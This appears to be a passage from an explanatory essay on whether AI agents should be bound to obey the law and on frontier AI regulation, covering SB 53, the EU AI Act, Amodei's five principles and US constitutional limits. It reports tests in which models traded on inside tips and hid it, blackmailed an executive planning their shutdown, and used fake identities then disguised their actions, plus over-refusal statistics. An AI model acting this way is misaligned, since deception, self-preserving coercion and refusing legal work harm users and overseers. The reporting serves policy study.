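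A person can pass a law exam and still commit fraud, so these results are weak evidence of obedience. Refusal rates are more relevant, and in OpenAI's own tests GPT-4.5 refused 85% to 99% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and complied with 71% to 85% of the harmless ones. If an agent with these rates received 10,000 requests, 100 of them illegal, it would carry out one illegal request and wrongly refuse 1,485 legal ones at the better end of both ranges. At the worse end, it would carry out 15 and wrongly refuse 2,871. However, OpenAI was testing whether a chatbot would produce forbidden content, which may not predict whether an agent would break the law.

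Researchers have also given models a chance to commit a crime. In 2023 the testing organisation Apollo Research had GPT-4 play a stock trader under pressure to make money, then gave it an inside tip. GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three quarters of runs and usually hid the reason from its manager. In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email and let them discover that an executive who planned to shut them down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The researchers designed these situations to tempt the models, so the figures do not show how often agents break the law in ordinary work.

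All of these models are now old, but newer ones have shown similar behaviour. Fourie describes a cybersecurity test that Britain's AI Security Institute ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 before its release. The model created several fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it changed its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Any licensing scheme would need a broad test of whether current agents obey the law, but nobody seems to have published one.

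The companies' own rules are also inconsistent. OpenAI's instructions for its models require them to "comply with applicable laws". Anthropic's original constitution for Claude, a list of principles used in training, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that the revised constitution no longer incorporates such legal texts.

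### Loopholes, bad laws and conflicting laws

Yampolskiy's old objection was that machines would find the loopholes in human law at least as well as people do. An agent that followed only the literal wording of a tax code could save its owner a lot of money in ways no legislator intended. An agent that looked for the purpose of each rule would exploit fewer loopholes but have more freedom to substitute its own view of what the legislators wanted. Judges have argued about these two approaches for generations. A developer that builds one of them into millions of agents will in effect choose that approach for everyone who uses those agents.

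Unjust laws are a problem for any agent that obeys without question. In 1850 the US Congress required officials and ordinary citizens to help capture people who had escaped from slavery. An agent that strictly obeyed such a law would have been a very efficient slave catcher. Disobedience has also helped change laws, as in the campaign against segregated buses in Alabama in the 1950s. O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. They do not claim that an agent should obey every law, and they give priority to basic ones such as the core of criminal and constitutional law.

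Part of the difficulty disappears if the law sets only a minimum. An agent could then refuse illegal orders and also some that are legal but cruel. But someone would still have to choose those extra limits, and the law's main appeal over a company's own list of values is that voters had some influence on it. That appeal is much weaker in a dictatorship, where a law-following agent could help the government enforce censorship.

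Agents that work across borders may have no course of action that is legal everywhere. An American court can order a cloud company to hand over data stored in Ireland, while European law restricts such transfers unless an international agreement allows them. An agent handling the data would have to break one of these laws. It could stop and ask a person, as a careful employee would, but a legislature would need to say whose law applies by default. Otherwise, owners could run their agents from the country with the weakest rules.

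### Perfect enforcement

Legislators often write rules assuming that people will occasionally break them and the police will ignore minor cases. Many drivers who support speed limits would hate a car that never exceeded one. In their workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of European data-protection law. If software enforced every provision automatically, rules that officials rarely apply could suddenly affect everyone.

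An agent that automatically obeys the law could also discriminate. It might learn from its training data that men commit more violent crime than women, and then refuse a man's request that it would have accepted from a woman. This could break anti-discrimination law even if nobody had told the agent to consider sex.

A single legal decision would also have far more effect. Today, when a judge misreads a law, other people can keep following their own interpretation until a higher court decides. If every AI agent adopted the new reading, one trial judge could change the behaviour of millions of them overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges should be the first to hear disputes about the law for AI agents. That would reduce the effect of one judge's peculiar views, though it would not help if the whole panel was wrong.

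### Can anyone build an agent that obeys?

O'Keefe first outlined the idea in a series of forum posts. In the discussion of *Law Following AI 1*, a reader objected that it was unnecessary because an AI that follows human preferences would obey any law that is plainly a good idea. The objection is fair if the AI follows the preferences of humanity in general, but it doesn't work for an agent that serves one employer, because a dishonest employer may prefer fraud.

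A more serious difficulty is that building a law-following agent is itself an alignment problem. Developers would have to give the agent a lasting motivation to obey, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge in the workshop proceedings that developers do not yet know how to make a system reliably do even what its user intends. An agent might also only imitate obedience, and Mythos 5's behaviour when challenged suggests that this concern is realistic.

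A legal duty could still make companies work harder on the problem, and it would give them a clearer target than "good values". Courts and legislatures publish their rules, so an outside tester can check an agent's conduct against them, although passing would not prove the agent is safe.

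## Does AI need laws of its own?

Legislators mostly wrote existing laws with people in mind. Some lawyers think these laws, with a few changes, are enough to govern AI agents. Others want separate laws for AI because it could do harm too quickly or on too large a scale for a court to remedy afterwards.

### The law of the horse

In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the federal judge Frank Easterbrook argued that internet law should not be a subject of its own. Courts have decided many cases about people who sold horses, raced them or were kicked by them. A course on "the law of the horse" would collect these cases and miss the principles of contract and injury that explain them. Easterbrook also thought lawyers' predictions about new technology were usually wrong, so he preferred clear general rules to rules designed for computers.

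Much of this applies to AI. The tribunal in the Air Canada case needed only the ordinary law of negligence. California's suit over the break-in at Hugging Face relies on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are both much older than AI. Easterbrook's warning about prediction has also held up. The European Union chose 10^25 operations as its threshold for the riskiest models when few had reached it. Frontier models now take about 10^27, according to David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and whose figures appear in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*

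Ryan Abbott, one of the two law professors who rejected punishing AI, made the modern case for equal treatment in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020). He argues that the law should not favour or burden an activity merely because a machine does it. This may require new legislation, because existing law often treats people and machines differently, but it does not require giving machines rights.

Payroll tax treats human and machine work differently. Suppose an office can pay a clerk $50,000 a year or buy software that does the same job for $52,000. An American employer also owes 7.65% payroll tax on the clerk's wages, which raises the clerk's cost to $53,825. The office buys the software, even though the clerk's wage is lower than the software's price. A legislature could remove this distortion by replacing the payroll tax with taxes that don't depend on who does the work. Equal treatment suits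 this case because the work is the same either way.

It suits traffic law less well. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless taxi after an illegal U-turn and had no driver to ticket. The state could treat the software as a driver. California can suspend the licence of a driver who collects four points in a year, and a minor violation usually adds one point. But suppose 10,000 cars share a fault and each makes one illegal turn. If each car counts as a driver, none loses its licence. If the software counts as one driver, it collects 10,000 points and the whole fleet must stop, even if an update could fix the fault that evening. A points system for individuals does not measure the things that matter here, which are how dangerous the fault is and how quickly the company repairs it. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice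 of the violation instead of ticketing a driver.

A driverless car can be identified by its number plate, but an AI that hacks a computer system can be harder to trace. Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only from OpenAI, so a general law against hacking was of little use until then.

### Acting before the harm

General law mostly acts after someone has been hurt. A judge can sometimes forbid dangerous conduct in advance, but only if someone knows about the danger and brings a case.

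The United States had this problem with medicines in 1937, when a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing its safety. It killed more than 100 people. No federal law required a safety test, so officials could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that they contained alcohol. Families could already sue over a death, but damages could not reverse it. In 1938 Congress required companies to give the government evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

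The same reasoning supports special rules for AI that might help someone make a biological weapon, or that might escape human control. It gives much less support to such rules for a chatbot that misquotes an airfare, since a refund repairs most of the damage.

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, answered Easterbrook in *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach* (1999). He argued that law, social norms, prices and architecture all constrain behaviour, and that online the architecture is computer code. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, so a ban on selling pornography to children works fairly well in shops. Website operators in 1999 could not see who was visiting, so the same ban was much less effective online. Legislators could restore its effect by changing the code, for example by having browsers signal that the user is a child.

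AI developers likewise decide whether an agent keeps a record of its actions and whether its owner can stop it. A law requiring such a record and a way for the owner to stop the agent would make the general laws against theft and hacking easier to enforce. Lessig shows why a technology may need rules of its own, but his argument doesn't address Easterbrook's doubt that legislators will choose good ones.

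### What the special laws add

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies on published safety plans and incident reports. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

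The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in caused neither. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Published plans have limits too. Zvi Mowshowitz complains on thezvi that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one that it treats as the real policy.

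Illinois' SB 315 adds independent audits to check whether developers do what they have promised. New York's RAISE Act adds registration. Developers had to start registering in November 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Officials can use the register to see whom to supervise, and they can act against a company that fails to register without waiting for it to cause harm.

The EU's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, while SB 53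 allows at most $1 million per violation.

As of early December 2026, neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined a frontier developer under these laws. The EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring software, until December 2027 at the earliest. The AI Act also exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, so it might not cover an experiment like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

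### Amodei's five principles

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough". Citing aircraft regulation as an example, he wanted qualified outside organisations to test frontier models before release, and a government agency to block or withdraw any that posed an unacceptable risk. His essay of 30 November goes further and also covers what companies do before a release. Amodei offers it as an "early outline" of a federal law with five principles:

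1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when it starts training the model and when it starts using it internally. It would disclose serious incidents, but could share sensitive details with regulators or evaluators without publishing them.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and would try to steal the company's secrets to check its defences. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
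3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with access like an employee's would work inside every frontier company, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait. Work on safety and security would probably be exempt.
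5. **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety, even if they posed no imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

The rules would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay proposes no threshold values and suggests that an agency such as CAISSI, the federal government's AI testing body, could set them.

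Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most cases. He would also keep civil liability, so AI companies would still pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had obeyed the new law. Keeping liability is sensible because a regulator may overlook a danger that a careful company would have noticed.

The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei compares it with the control rods of a nuclear reactor. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he thinks AI cannot yet build its successors without people but could become able to in the near future. Its effect depends on how much better the new model is, because researchers could keep using the old one during the wait:

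setback = length of the wait × (1 − research pace with the old model ÷ research pace with the new one)

Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it three times as fast. A 90-day wait then sets the company back by only 30 days. If the new model would make research 20 times as fast, the setback is 81 days. The wait therefore delays the company most when progress is about to speed up sharply, which is when people most need the time.

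It would also limit a company to between four and six rounds of self-improvement a year. That could prevent a takeoff in which one model builds the next within days, but each round could be a large step. A company might also avoid the wait by training many models, each only slightly better than the last. To prevent this, regulators would have to compare each model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

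### Critics of the principles

Representative Greg Casar responded to the essay by calling again for the ban on superintelligence that he and Bernie Sanders have proposed. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that nothing in the plan "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Yoon is probably right that the waiting period would not stop such an acceleration. The fifth principle could, but only if the agency set strict thresholds and refused to relax them.

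Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about how much time people need. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Amodei estimates that the United States leads China by at most 12 months. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume the work as slowly as it could without losing its lead. If he is right that reducing the risk that far would take many years, no purely domestic law can gain enough time.

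Other critics fear regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit its largest firms. Sacks points to a draft bill that Anthropic's lobbyists circulated in Congress, which defines frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations. He argues that a start-up that adapted a freely available model of that size would face the full set of rules. But according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework Anthropic published in June also had a financial threshold, and covered only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. A law that kept this threshold would exempt nearly every start-up, so leaving it out would be a better reason for suspicion than the compute threshold.

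Hot Air's blog post *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that outside evaluators would not be independent, because the safety organisations able to do the work have long-standing financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The post exaggerates in describing them all as working for Anthropic in practice, but there are few qualified evaluators and many know one another. A law could require evaluators to disclose such ties and let the government, rather than the company, choose the evaluator.

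Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the principles but doubts that Anthropic will support them. The draft bill would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent, and the essay rejects both positions. Bullock proposes that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic endorses it.

OpenAI's proposals have a related weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the company's June framework specified how to override state law in far more detail than how to measure a model's abilities or who would assess them. Legislators who adopt a company's draft should look closely at what it leaves for later.

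### What the US Constitution allows

Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, which clearly includes the AI industry. The main limits come from the First Amendment, which protects speech.

Federal appeals courts have accepted that computer code can be speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), one of them still upheld an order against distributing a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A limit on training runs, or on releasing a model that helps people make pathogens, could probably survive a free-speech challenge for the same reason. An agency that refused a licence because it disliked a model's political answers would almost certainly lose.

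Licensing also raises the problem of prior restraint, which means stopping speech before anyone hears it. Maryland once required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court rejected this system because the board could delay a film for a long time and the cinema had to start any court case. The Court demanded quick decisions and put the burden of proof on the censor. A model's answers may not count as speech, however. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, at an early stage of a case, that a chatbot's answers were speech. A cautious legislature would still give an AI licensing agency firm deadlines and let developers appeal quickly.

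Courts may block even a duty to publish. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the reports required them to give opinions on disputed questions. SB 53 asks mostly for facts about tests and procedures, so it is more likely to survive a legal challenge, but a developer could argue that an estimate of catastrophic risk is also an opinion.

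Restrictions on research are hardest to defend when they apply to publication. The government can regulate a dangerous experiment, as it already does with some pathogens, and it can refuse to pay for research. But forbidding a scientist to publish a better way to train models is a prior restraint, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to allow one even for secret Pentagon documents. A halt on large training runs is therefore much more likely to survive in court than MIRI's proposed restrictions on research into training methods.

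Embedded evaluators could face a different objection, under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches of businesses too. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels could not first contest the demand before a neutral official. The Court allows exceptions for closely regulated industries, but said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Banks accept supervision as part of the system that charters and insures them, but AI developers have no such charter. Congress could license AI developers on condition that they accept inspection, or give them a quick way to challenge an evaluator's demand.
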